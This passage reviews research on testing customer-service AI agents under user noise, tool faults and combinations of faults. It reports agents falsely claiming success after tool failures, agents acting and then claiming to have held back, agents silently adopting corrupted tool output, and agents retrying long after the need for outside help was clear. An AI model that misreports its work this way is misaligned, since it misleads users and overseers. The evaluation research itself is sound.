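Better simulators are hard to recognise without good measures. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Some faulty users approved broken work, pursued the wrong goal or favoured a particular agent. The measures adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none of the ten, and three other sets detected five or six each.

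One reason is that the index compares averages over many conversations, and a simulated user who asks for the wrong product in a natural style can leave those averages unchanged. But the adapted measures also missed users who gave all their requirements at the start, a habit close to one that the original index counts. The change of setting may be partly responsible, since these users were building things such as web apps and games rather than asking for refunds. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults, but they designed those measures with these weaknesses in mind.

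They also partly answer the objection to role-play by drawing on 351 sessions in which people pursued their own projects, so the goals and complaints were real. None of the six simulators they tested was best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, matching users as a group, and staying faithful to the individual user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and found that the simulators miss some human behaviours and add others that real users don't show. As a first step towards a remedy, it combines two simulators with different strengths.

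### When the reward and the customer disagree

All the τ-bench success rates above come from the automatic reward. Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants rated 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0 as successful, and 33 percent of those with a reward of 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Together with the success rate of 63.6 percent, these figures imply that the reward did not match the participant's judgment in nearly half of all conversations. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

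When the participants and the reward disagree, either may be wrong. A participant sees the conversation and some of the agent's steps, but doesn't check the final database. If the agent says it has refunded the credit card but changes the wrong order, the participant may report a success. The reward correctly records a failure, and a real customer would discover the error later. In other cases, the answer key may be faulty or leave out an acceptable solution.

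Correct refusals have the opposite effect. Of the conversations where participants said company policy had prevented the agent from completing the request, 81 percent had a reward of 1. The agent may have acted correctly, but the customer still left without the refund. A single number can't show whether the agent completed the request or correctly refused it.

GPT-5.1 answered the same survey as a simulated customer, but its ratings don't substitute for people's. It rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but rated task completion slightly lower.

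The disagreement affects robustness scores too. If user noise lowers the reward by 10 points, the success rate that customers report may fall by more, by less or not at all. An agent that asks three extra questions after a vague request could still earn the full reward while annoying the customer. Evaluators could measure the change by surveying people after both clean and noisy conversations, then checking the database for errors that people could not see.

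## What failure under an injected fault shows

An agent may also tell a customer something false because a tool returned false information. Suppose a passenger asks to change flights, and the reservation tool returns "success" without changing anything. The agent then tells the passenger that the flight has been changed. Most people would blame the tool if the agent had seen only that message, but they would blame the agent if it had looked up the reservation after the tool call and seen the old flight. A score that records only whether the agent relied on the false message would be the same in both cases.

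### When the contrary evidence arrived

To separate such runs, He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, injected faults into τ-bench's shop and airline and specified which observations would refute each one. Valid counterevidence has to meet five conditions:

- It comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false message, such as the reservation record.
- It concerns the same reservation.
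- It describes the reservation after the attempted change, with no other change in between.
- The injected fault has not altered it to agree with the false message.
- It contradicts the message given what the agent knows, without facts that only the evaluators have.

He and colleagues then locate two moments in each run. *T_E* is when the counterevidence has fully reached the agent, and *T_S* is when the agent first sends a message or makes a call that depends on the affected fact. The counterevidence is early if *T_E* < *T_S*, late if it arrives after *T_S*, and absent if it never arrives.

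A case is included only if some permitted series of calls would reveal the counterevidence before first use. This is stricter than the solvability constraint, which requires that the agent can complete the task but not that it can discover the error in time.

The benchmark has 30 cases for each of four faults. The first moves a return flight to an earlier date, which contradicts the outbound flight in the same tool response. The second changes the payment type but not the payment identifier. The third gives an ordered item the wrong option, such as a different colour, which the agent can check against the shop's product record. The fourth is the flight change that never happened. In 1,191 runs, He and colleagues tested five agent configurations, each with a different model, on tasks that the agent had already completed without a fault. Their main analysis uses one run per case and model.

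For the two faults where the same response also contained evidence against the wrong value, agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs and on the wrong payment type in 89 of 150. These are fairly clear failures of the agent, though it may not have noticed the evidence in its input.

The results for the false flight changes depend much more on timing:

| Counterevidence | Runs | Runs that relied on the false success | Share |
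|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 57 | 17 | 30% |
| Late | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Absent | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| All | 141 | 101 | 72% |

In 44 runs, the agent relied on the fault and eventually saw counterevidence. It saw that evidence before first using the faulty claim in 17 of them and afterward in the other 27. The headline rate of 72 percent correctly measures how often the fault spread. But only 17 of the 101 failures involved an agent relying on a claim after seeing evidence that contradicted it, and at least 13 of those 17 came from one model, deepseek-flash.

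The other 84 failures are partly the agents' fault, because they could have checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna read it before using the result in all 29 of its runs and was misled once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never read it in 30 runs and was misled every time. But according to the tool's documentation, "success" means the change has gone through, and checking every such message requires extra calls.

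The interface also affects how often agents check. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents read it back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false success rose from 76 to all 115. That increase followed a change in the interface, so it can't be attributed to the model alone.

The timing of the counterevidence also affects whether the agent still maintains the false claim at the end of a run. It did so in 14 of the 17 runs with early counterevidence, but had dropped the claim in 26 of the 27 with late counterevidence. A benchmark that scores only the final message would therefore give the late group credit for recovering, even though the agent had already relied on the claim and dropping it doesn't undo what the agent or the passenger did because of it.

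An agent may also find the correct data and then fail to use it. *RITE* (2026), a test of silent tool errors in online shopping, describes an agent that fetched the correct data again but later overwrote it in its reasoning. The benchmark therefore gives separate scores for fetching the evidence again and for completing the task.

This kind of analysis is hard to automate. Human reviewers agreed closely on the step where an agent first relied on a fault, but the best automatic method found that exact step in only 51 percent of cases.

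### What the agent already knew

An agent can also use its own knowledge to recognize that a tool is wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the output of three tools for 14 models. To separate the models' failures from the tools', they separately examined questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. On these questions, the models still adopted the corrupted content 56.4 percent of the time with web search and 33.5 percent of the time with a program that does arithmetic.

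Failures on arithmetic are stronger evidence against the agent than failures on search. A model's knowledge of who holds an office may be out of date, so trusting a search result over memory is often sensible, but arithmetic doesn't change. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models adopted a corrupted number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted corrupted content included a warning to the user.

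Agents can also recover from a fault without acknowledging it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models and six kinds of alteration, 87.5 percent of the judged runs still reached the correct answer. In 54.8 percent, the agent reached it without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually did not notice wrong evidence that read fluently.

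The high recovery rate is compatible with the failures in SSCBench. Agents in the belief-revision study could keep searching with working tools before they answered, while an agent that announces a flight change has already acted. The study also started only from runs that had succeeded, and some agents may have known the answers from training. Silent recovery is enough for a trivia question, but it may not be when someone has already acted on the error. A correct answer alone also doesn't show whether the agent rejected the wrong evidence or never used it. AgentNoiseBench's step-by-step success rule would catch some of these cases.

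### Failures that come from the surrounding software

Some failures depend on the software between the model and its tools. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, while injecting crashes, lost responses and repeated requests. Because each version received the same responses, the model did not cause the differences between them.

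In 200 crash and replay trials, three simple versions of the software each repeated an action 117 times, while the full version never did. The full version gives each action a fixed identifier so the receiving system can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, a property called idempotency. On a benchmark that counted double refunds, the same model would score very differently with the two kinds of software.

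Preventing duplicate actions doesn't establish whether an action went through. Xu switched off only the step in which the software checks with the receiving system after a crash to see whether the action went through. No action was repeated, but the outcome remained unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action. An agent in that position has no basis for reporting success or failure, so it makes little sense to mark it down for reporting the outcome as unknown. The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. All the versions came from one author and ran against a test system, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

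How a model responds to an error also depends on how the error is presented. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on errors that called for a retry, a corrected call, or stopping and telling the user. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95 percent of cases if the error stayed in the tool's response, as it usually does. It stopped in only 2 percent when the software deleted the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's earlier message. When the software left the failed call in place and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped in 100 percent of cases.

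This is an extreme case, and without the two larger Llama models in the study the two forms of the note did about equally well on average. But an evaluator who used only the form with the deletion would wrongly conclude that Llama-3.3-70B cannot recognise a hopeless error. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides further evidence from four models, whose success rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent when the faulty tool result included a notice about what had gone wrong. A failure under an injected fault is therefore a result for a particular model in particular software, and a benchmark should describe both.

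### What the solvability constraint leaves out

Wang and colleagues keep their noisy tasks solvable so that they can blame failures on the agent. But an agent still has to choose what to do if a refund system is down for the whole test. It could tell the customer that the refund failed, ask a member of staff for help, try the same call 50 times, or claim that the money is on its way. Keeping every task solvable leaves out the cases that would show which of these an agent does. It also makes persistence look better than it is, because an agent that never gives up loses little beyond time when a solution always exists. Permanent faults make up 91 percent of the profile in MCP-Injector, and even if bug reports exaggerate their share, a deployed agent will meet some that it cannot work around.

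Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, show how large this gap can be. They took 102 solvable programming tasks, injected 12 kinds of obstacle, and ran eight models for a total of 19,371 runs. The right response depends on what is broken:

| Situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| The source files are read-only | Check for a permitted fix, then ask for help |
| The agent cannot read the tests | Save useful changes and say that they are untested |
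| The sandbox fails twice, then recovers | Retry and carry on |
| The reported bug no longer exists | Check, then report the mismatch |

For each obstacle that does not go away by itself, Chen, Zhao and colleagues define how much the agent must see before the situation is clear. For example, the agent needs to see both a denied edit and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions before it has enough evidence that only outside help will work. They mark the step when the agent has this evidence and examine what it does next, much as He and colleagues compare evidence with first use.

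On obstacles that needed outside help, agents had enough evidence in 98.6 percent of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0 percent of runs used up the budget of 80 steps. When agents also had a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, only 6.7 percent of runs used up the budget. The original setup already let agents end a task and mark the result as unverified, so the difference can't be due to agents having no way to stop. Much of this persistence may come from an interface that never makes asking for help an obvious choice, rather than from the model.

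### Scoring the decision to stop

A benchmark that includes impossible tasks needs to check that they are impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) created such tasks by removing tools, and human reviewers confirmed that 176 of 187 tasks with one tool removed were impossible, as were 92 of 96 with several removed. In most of the others, another tool could do the same job or the user's request already contained the missing information. An agent that completed one of these tasks would have been marked wrong.

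A test of whether agents stop when they should also needs matching tasks that they should complete, since otherwise an agent that always refuses would do well. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask a question. The agent has to get both right, so it scores 0 if it always acts or always refuses. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right. On tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. Scoring by pairs is more suitable here than the robustness gap, which assumes that the right outcome is the same with and without the fault.

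Averaging scores across tasks with and without an alternative path can hide a poor policy. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a graceful stop as a success when a permanent fault leaves no other path, but requires the agent to take an alternative path when one exists. Only a quarter of its tasks have no alternative path, so an agent that always stopped gracefully at a permanent fault would score about 25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 percent on permanent faults with visible error messages under the standard prompt. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show whether it was stopping too readily, failing to find alternative paths, or both.

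Temporary faults also test whether agents stop too soon. In ten of Chen, Zhao and colleagues' runs with the help tool available, agents handed over the task without any repair, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls.

Evaluators have to check both what the agent does and what it tells the user. In 115 of Liu, Zhang and colleagues' runs, the agent carried out the action and then claimed to have held back. A language model reading only the final message would have passed all 115. In 17.8 percent of runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but never explained that it had stopped, which leaves the user waiting.

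In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) test only how agents report failures, by starting each of 100 tasks after a tool has visibly failed. Six models falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of responses. An instruction to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3 percent, and a required format with fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action lowered it to 0.8 percent. In the first three models tested, false claims were concentrated in tasks where the user demanded a choice or asked the agent to hide the failure, and were close to zero with neutral requests. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many tasks in the benchmark pressure the agent in these ways. Zhu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they included no matching tasks with working tools, so they can't tell whether the format makes agents report failures that never happened.

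An honest report can still be of little use to the person who takes over. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues' study, a language model rated 74.1 percent of the requests for help as containing enough information to act on. Nearly all of them named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent did not fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. If the task was a refund, this gap could leave staff unsure whether the money had already been sent.

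## Whether robustness to single faults extends to combinations

Agents often get past one problem by relying on something that still works. If a customer forgets to say which booking they mean, the agent can look it up. If the reservation system returns the wrong date, the customer may notice and correct it. But when the customer is vague and the record is wrong, the agent has nothing reliable to check against. An agent could therefore handle each problem well alone and still fail most tasks that involve both.

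Few noise benchmarks would reveal this, because most add one type of noise at a time. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. It altered one of four sources of information (the request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions) by removing something, adding irrelevant material or introducing an error, for a total of 12 types of noise. The average score fell from 70 to 55 on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25 to 18 on tasks with everyday software.

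Xu, Han and colleagues use a checking step to reject any noisy task in which more than one source has changed, so they can trace each drop in performance to a single source. They name compound noise as future work. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, likewise apply 22 types of noise one at a time. They always put a runtime fault on the first tool call, so that its position can't affect the comparison.

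### What to expect without an interaction

Two unrelated problems usually cause more failures than one, so a lower score with both is not in itself evidence that they interact. We need to know what the score would be if they didn't.

Let p(clean) be the clean score, and p(A) and p(B) the scores with noise A alone and noise B alone. Noise A preserves a share p(A)/p(clean) of the clean successes. If noise B removes the same share of successes whether or not A is present, then

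expected joint score = p(clean) × [p(A)/p(clean)] × [p(B)/p(clean)] = p(A) × p(B) / p(clean)

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on clean tasks, 0.64 with vague requests and 0.60 with wrong records. The independence baseline for both faults together is 0.64 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.48. An observed joint score of 0.46 is well below either single score, but it is close to this baseline and so shows almost no interaction, while a joint score of 0.30 would show a strong one. For three types of noise, the baseline is the product of the three single scores divided by the square of the clean score.

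Small interactions take many attempts to detect. Even if the baseline were known exactly, an evaluator would need about 60 attempts for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 0.30 from 0.48, and nearly 5,000 for the same chance of distinguishing 0.46 from 0.48.

The baseline also assumes that the tasks that fail because of one type of noise are unrelated to those that fail because of the other. Out of 100 tasks in the example, vague requests make the agent fail 16 that it would otherwise complete, and wrong records make it fail 20. If the 16 are all among the 20, the joint score without any interaction is 0.60. If the two sets don't overlap, it is 0.44. Any score in this range is therefore compatible with no interaction, and 0.30 is still far below it.

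Some overlap is likely, because a task that is fragile in one way tends to be fragile in others. Xu, Han and colleagues compared how much each task suffered from each of their 12 types of noise. All 66 correlations between types were positive, mostly around 0.4, and 58 were clearly above zero. The true expected score is therefore probably somewhat higher than the formula gives, and evaluators could miss a mild interaction when a score matches the formula. Those who run each task several times can reduce the problem by calculating the baseline for each task and then averaging.

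### How many combinations there are

The ten noise types in AgentNoiseBench form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If each type can strike early, in the middle or late in a task, every pair has 9 possible timings and every triple has 27, which makes 405 combinations for pairs and 3,240 for triples. Testing the pairs alone on 50 tasks, with four attempts at each, would take 81,000 rollouts per agent.

Every combination also needs its own solvability check. If a booking record is missing a date, the agent can still get it from a customer who knows it, and if the customer forgets the date, the agent can find it in a complete record. Each fault alone leaves the task solvable, but the two together can make it impossible, and the very low joint score would look like a strong interaction.

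### What combined tests have found

#### Tool-calling models

The most direct evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested seven models on five pairs of disturbances, each at a medium and a heavy level. The table shows average success rates in percent, compared with a clean score of 98. The scores for the milder disturbance and the baseline are calculated from the published averages.

| Level | Harsher disturbance alone | Milder disturbance alone | Independence baseline | Both together |
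|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 62 | 89 | 56 | 45 |
| Heavy | 29 | 72 | 22 | 20 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that combinations of faults often cause failures that the single scores don't predict. They compare the joint score with the average of the two single scores and find it about 31 points lower at both the medium and heavy levels. The joint score is also about 11 points below the independence baseline at the medium level, which suggests a real interaction. At the heavy level it is less than 2 points below that baseline, so the single losses explain nearly all of the drop.

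This calculation is rough, because a baseline computed from averages can differ from the average of the baselines for each pair. Each combination of model, pair and level also had only 16 test cases. The pairs were not a random sample, because Zheng and colleagues left out combinations on which nearly every attempt failed. Some of the strongest interactions may have been among those.

The two most harmful pairs both included competing evidence in the tool's output. One combined it with easily confused tools, and the other with a self-contradictory request. In both, the model started out unsure and then received evidence that could support the wrong choice. Two other pairs, at one of the two levels, scored 8 to 11 points higher than the harsher disturbance alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a second disturbance can make the trouble more obvious, but also that the result may come from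 differences between the test cases.

All of these tasks involve a single tool call. In a longer task, an agent has more chances to recover but also more chances to build on a mistake, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

#### Prompts

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They altered the questions with pairs of small text changes, including typos, split words and stray quotation marks. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than either change alone. In a few pairs, the changes partly cancelled each other out, though Romanou and colleagues found little sign that this happens systematically.

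A drop this large probably involves an interaction. Averaged over six tests, the worst single change to the wording lowered this model's score by about 8.5 points, and the worst padding around the prompt lowered it by about 16.5. Without an interaction, the two together would lower it by less than 25 points. The comparison is not conclusive, because each change alone may lower the MMLU score by more than these averages.

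The order of the changes also affected accuracy, and the same may well be true for tool outputs. If a noise generator pads a record with log messages and then cuts it off at a fixed length, the padding can push the customer's booking date past the cut, whereas the date may remain if the generator cuts the record first. Evaluators who combine types of noise should therefore report the order in which they apply them.

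Otherwise, these results are weak evidence of how large the effects are for agents. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and it had to answer immediately, whereas an agent can ask the customer what they meant.

#### Robots

The most dramatic figures come from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tests models that control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. It has 42 types of disturbance and includes 20 combinations of two or three, tested on five models. The table shows some of the results for one model, π0.5, which succeeded on 93.3 percent of undisturbed attempts.

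| Combination | Single scores | Independence baseline | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed container opening + new object colour | 70.0, 92.5 | 69 | 12.5 |
| Changed container opening + arm and gripper out of step | 70.0, 83.8 | 63 | 12.1 |
| Changed container opening + arm and gripper out of step + new table texture | 70.0, 83.8, 94.2 | 63 | 12.9 |
| Dropped object + reworded instruction | 65.3, 94.2 | 66 | 17.5 |
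| Resized object + new table texture | 80.8, 94.2 | 82 | 80.8 |
| Blocked destination + displaced robot joints | 19.8, 78.3 | 17 | 73.8 |

In the first three combinations, all five models fell to between 9.2 and 12.9 percent, while the baselines ranged from 48 to 89 percent. Taken at face value, this is a very large interaction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that a joint score below the weakest single score does not establish an interaction, but these scores are also far below the independence baseline.

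The test itself may be flawed, though. It uses eight tasks, so a model that always succeeds on one and always fails on the rest scores 12.5 percent. All 15 results are close to that figure, and all three combinations include the changed container opening. It would be odd for five different models to lose only a few points to a new colour and then fail about seven tasks in eight once the opening changes as well. Either a set-up error or a combination that makes most of the tasks impossible would produce the same pattern. Human reviewers checked 1,648 test scenes, but that is about the number expected from the single disturbances alone (42 types on 40 tasks, minus invalid cases), so they may not have checked the combinations.

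The last row strengthens the suspicion. All five models did far better with both disturbances than with the blocked destination alone, even though displacing a robot's joints shouldn't make a blocked destination easier to reach. Perhaps the blocking object appeared at a different moment in the combined runs, or not at all.

By contrast, when a resized object is combined with a new texture, the single-disturbance scores predict π0.5's result almost exactly. The other four models fell 5 to 10 points short of their baselines. Some robustness to single disturbances therefore carries over to combinations, at least when both disturbances are mild.

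Robots are a distant comparison for customer service agents, because two changes to a physical scene can interfere with each other and these robots can't ask anyone for help. The results are stronger evidence that evaluators need to validate combined tests than of how often a vague request and a failed tool call would together cause an agent to fail.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have also faced more combinations than they can test for decades. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. They argue that testers can skip nearly all of these settings because real failures rarely depend on many conditions at once.

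One study examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of settings could have detected the flaws in 97 percent, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurred only when a device's altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports the same limit of six across thousands of failure reports.

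Such reports may undercount complex failures. A failure that needs eight conditions at once rarely occurs, and testers who see it once may be unable to reproduce it. Still, the data are good evidence that simple combinations can expose many failures in ordinary software.

A covering array takes advantage of this by testing many combinations in each run. The array below has four factors with three values each, or 81 possible combinations, and covers every pair of values in nine runs.

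| Run | Customer's request | Tool fault | When it starts | Calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Timeout | Early | 1 |
| 2 | Clear | Cut-off record | Middle | 3 |
| 3 | Clear | Wrong record | Late | 5 |
| 4 | Vague | Timeout | Middle | 5 |
| 5 | Vague | Cut-off record | Late | 1 |
| 6 | Vague | Wrong record | Early | 3 |
| 7 | Contradictory | Timeout | Late | 3 |
| 8 | Contradictory | Cut-off record | Early | 5 |
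| 9 | Contradictory | Wrong record | Middle | 1 |

Any two values from different columns appear together in exactly one run. For example, run 6 combines a vague request with a wrong record, and in run 3 a late fault affects five calls. There are 54 such pairs, and each run covers six.

This approach saves more runs as the number of factors grows. Covering all pairs takes at least *v*² runs when each factor has *v* values, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that practical arrays need up to two or three times as many. If each of ten noise types can be absent or occur early, in the middle or late, each has four values, and roughly 16 to 48 conditions would cover all 405 pairs. Covering all 3,240 triples would take at least 4³ = 64 conditions, and perhaps up to 200.

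#### Where the method may fail for agents

One failed run is enough to reveal a bug in a program that always gives the same result. An agent's results vary from run to run, so each of the nine runs in the table is a condition with dozens of attempts.

Large arrays also put too much noise into each run. If the four values occur equally often, a typical run has seven or eight of the ten noise types active at once. Even if each type independently preserved 90 percent of successes, seven together would preserve only 48 percent, so a low score would be expected and hard to interpret. Evaluators can instead limit the number of types active in each run. If timing is ignored, 17 conditions with three types each cover every pair of the ten types.

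Some combinations of faults make no sense. For example, if a request times out, the agent never receives the record, so an error in the record has no effect. Zheng and colleagues excluded many pairs for a similar reason. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) addresses how to build a test array that excludes such pairs, but test designers first have to identify them.

The theory also works best when each factor has a small set of distinct values. Testers of ordinary software group similar inputs and assume that one example represents the whole group. That assumption may not hold for a value like "vague request", which covers many wordings, because Romanou and colleagues found that stray quotation marks alone can change a model's answers. Evaluators can sample several wordings for each value, but this requires more attempts.

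Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. Agents are an extreme case because each action changes what they see next. The array above includes the starting time of one fault but not what the agent had already done by then.

It is also unclear whether the limit of six conditions applies to language models. Programmers write explicit conditions into their code, and a bug often appears only when two or three of them are met together. A language model may instead get slightly worse with each additional distraction until it fails, without any particular pair causing the failure. No study has yet counted how many simultaneous conditions trigger failures in deployed agents.

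Covering arrays are therefore more useful for finding suspicious combinations than for measuring their effects. If run 6 scores far below its baseline, evaluators can repeat it with a clear request, then with a correct record, and then with an early fault that affects only one call, to see which change restores the score. They can use the remaining attempts to test pairs of faults where each removes the remedy for the other, such as a forgetful customer and an incomplete record, and faults that occur together in their logs.

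## Noise that changes during and between tasks

A covering array fixes the start and length of every fault before the agent makes its first call. With real services and customers, failures often come in clusters, the agent's own behaviour can cause new problems, and a tool may work differently from one task to the next. Noise added at a fixed rate omits all of this, which helps some agents and hurts others.

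### Failures that cluster in time

Suppose a booking service fails on 10 percent of calls. If each call fails independently, three attempts in a row fail 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But an overloaded server usually stays overloaded for a while. If a failure is followed by another 70 percent of the time, three attempts in a row fail 4.9 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 49 times as often.

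The average failure rate is still 10 percent if calls that follow a success fail about 3.3 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.033 ≈ 0.1). A benchmark that reports only the average rate would give the same figure for both services, but agents would perform very differently on them. The table shows how often an agent completes a task that needs ten successful calls.

| Agent | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
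|---|---|---|
| Never retries | 35% | 66% |
| Retries a failed call at once, up to twice | 99% | 82% |

Clustering concentrates the same number of failures in fewer tasks, which helps an agent that never retries. An agent that retries does worse, because its second and third attempts often fall in the same outage as the first. Retrying adds 64 points when failures are independent but only 16 when they are clustered.

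Clustering also makes it worthwhile to wait. In this example, the chance that the service is still failing *n* steps after a failure, where a step is the time one call takes, is

0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3)^*n*

After a failed call, the chance of failure is 70 percent one step later, 22 percent after five steps and 12 percent after ten. An agent that waits ten steps before retrying is therefore almost as likely to succeed as if the outage had never happened. When failures are independent, waiting doesn't help, so a test that draws each fault separately can't distinguish agents that wait from agents that retry immediately.

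Agents have mostly been tested on faults that pass quickly or never pass. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on ToolMaze, the benchmark from *When Tools Fail*. The model succeeded on 70 percent of tasks when there were no faults, 67 percent when visible faults soon passed, and 27 percent when visible faults never did. An outage of four or five calls lies in between, and the agent has to judge whether to wait or look for another way. MCP-Injector has a schedule for such intermittent faults, but they almost never occurred.

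### Noise that responds to the agent

An agent can also cause noise itself. Suppose a service accepts 20 calls a minute, and an agent normally makes 15. If one call times out and the agent retries it six times within the minute, it makes 21 calls, and the service starts rejecting requests that would otherwise have worked. Because rejected calls also count towards the limit, more retries keep the agent over it. Pausing after the timeout would have avoided the rejections.

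Most injected faults don't depend on how the agent behaves. *ReliabilityBench*, for example, draws rate-limit errors at random, so slowing down doesn't make an agent less likely to get one on any given call. Agents do sometimes make many extra calls when a tool stops working. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 8.1 tool calls per task in the original environment and 20.6 in a version with some tools removed, and attributes the increase to retry loops. The extra calls only used up tokens in the simulation, but a real service might have blocked the agent.

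Customers react to the agent too. Someone who has to give the same order number twice may write shorter replies, leave out details or demand to speak to a person. The agent then has less information and is more likely to make another mistake. A simulated customer can respond to the conversation, but evaluators usually set the amount of user noise in advance, so an agent that makes no mistakes gets the same difficult customer as one that makes several. Chen, Cai and colleagues, for example, rewrite the customer's behaviour before the task starts.

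Fixed noise therefore probably understates the difference between careful and careless agents. It can also reward habits that backfire in real use. Retrying quickly and asking many questions both help against noise that never gets worse, but rapid retries can trigger a rate limit and too many questions can annoy customers.

#### What a log can't show

Recorded conversations contain real reactions, but only to the agent that took part in them. If that agent asked a customer for an order number and the agent being tested asks for an email address, the log doesn't contain the customer's answer to the new question.

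Even if the two agents are similar, their actions soon differ. If the new agent matches the old one at 90 percent of steps, it follows a 20-step recorded conversation to the end only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). The conversations it does finish are likely to be routine ones, where there is only one sensible thing to do. A simulator trained on the logs can fill in the missing replies, but only with predictions.

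A noise profile taken from logs has a related flaw, because it partly reflects the behavior of the agent that produced them. If that agent triggered many rate limits by retrying too fast, an evaluator who copies their frequency will make a new agent face rate limits just as often, even if it retries more slowly.

Logs are much better evidence for events that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as a server outage or a software release. To study events that depend on the agent's behaviour, a company can vary that behaviour. For example, if it randomly assigns how long the agent waits after a failed call, the log will show how the service responds to each waiting time.

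### Changes during a task

Several recent benchmarks build change into the environment. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, where events occur whether or not the agent acts. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, each with a graph showing which events must come before others. In one example, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks in a chat app, but the mother replies by email.

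The annotators also listed the smallest set of state-changing actions that solves each task. A checker compares the agent's actions with this list, including their order and timing, and ignores how the agent looked things up. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent answered and uses a language model to compare free text. The checker agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, compared with 72 percent for a language model that judged whole runs on its own.

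GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was the best model overall in the original study. It succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks that mainly require a long series of actions, but on only 40 percent of those that require adapting to a later event. Yang and colleagues report 79 and 55 percent for the newer GPT-5.5, so agents have improved at adapting but still succeed less often when they have to adapt.

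Gaia2 includes one real form of feedback. Its clock keeps running while the model thinks, so a slow agent faces a different sequence of events from a fast one. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0 percent, but 34 percent when Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time. GPT-5.5 scored only 4 percent with the clock running.

Otherwise, the simulated world hardly reacts to mistakes. When the checker has the annotated solution, it starts the next turn only if the agent completed the last one correctly, and ends the run if not. On the test set, where the checker doesn't have the solution, the next turn begins whenever the agent messages the user, regardless of what the agent has done, so a friend could reply to a message that the agent never sent. These rules keep the tasks checkable, but they don't test how an agent handles the consequences of its own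 errors.

Gaia2 also has a setting with random tool errors and irrelevant events, such as spam. On a subset of 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31 percent without this noise, 35 percent with low noise, 24 percent with medium noise and 8 percent with high noise. As in AgentNoiseBench, the designers chose how strong the noise was.

#### Events written by a language model

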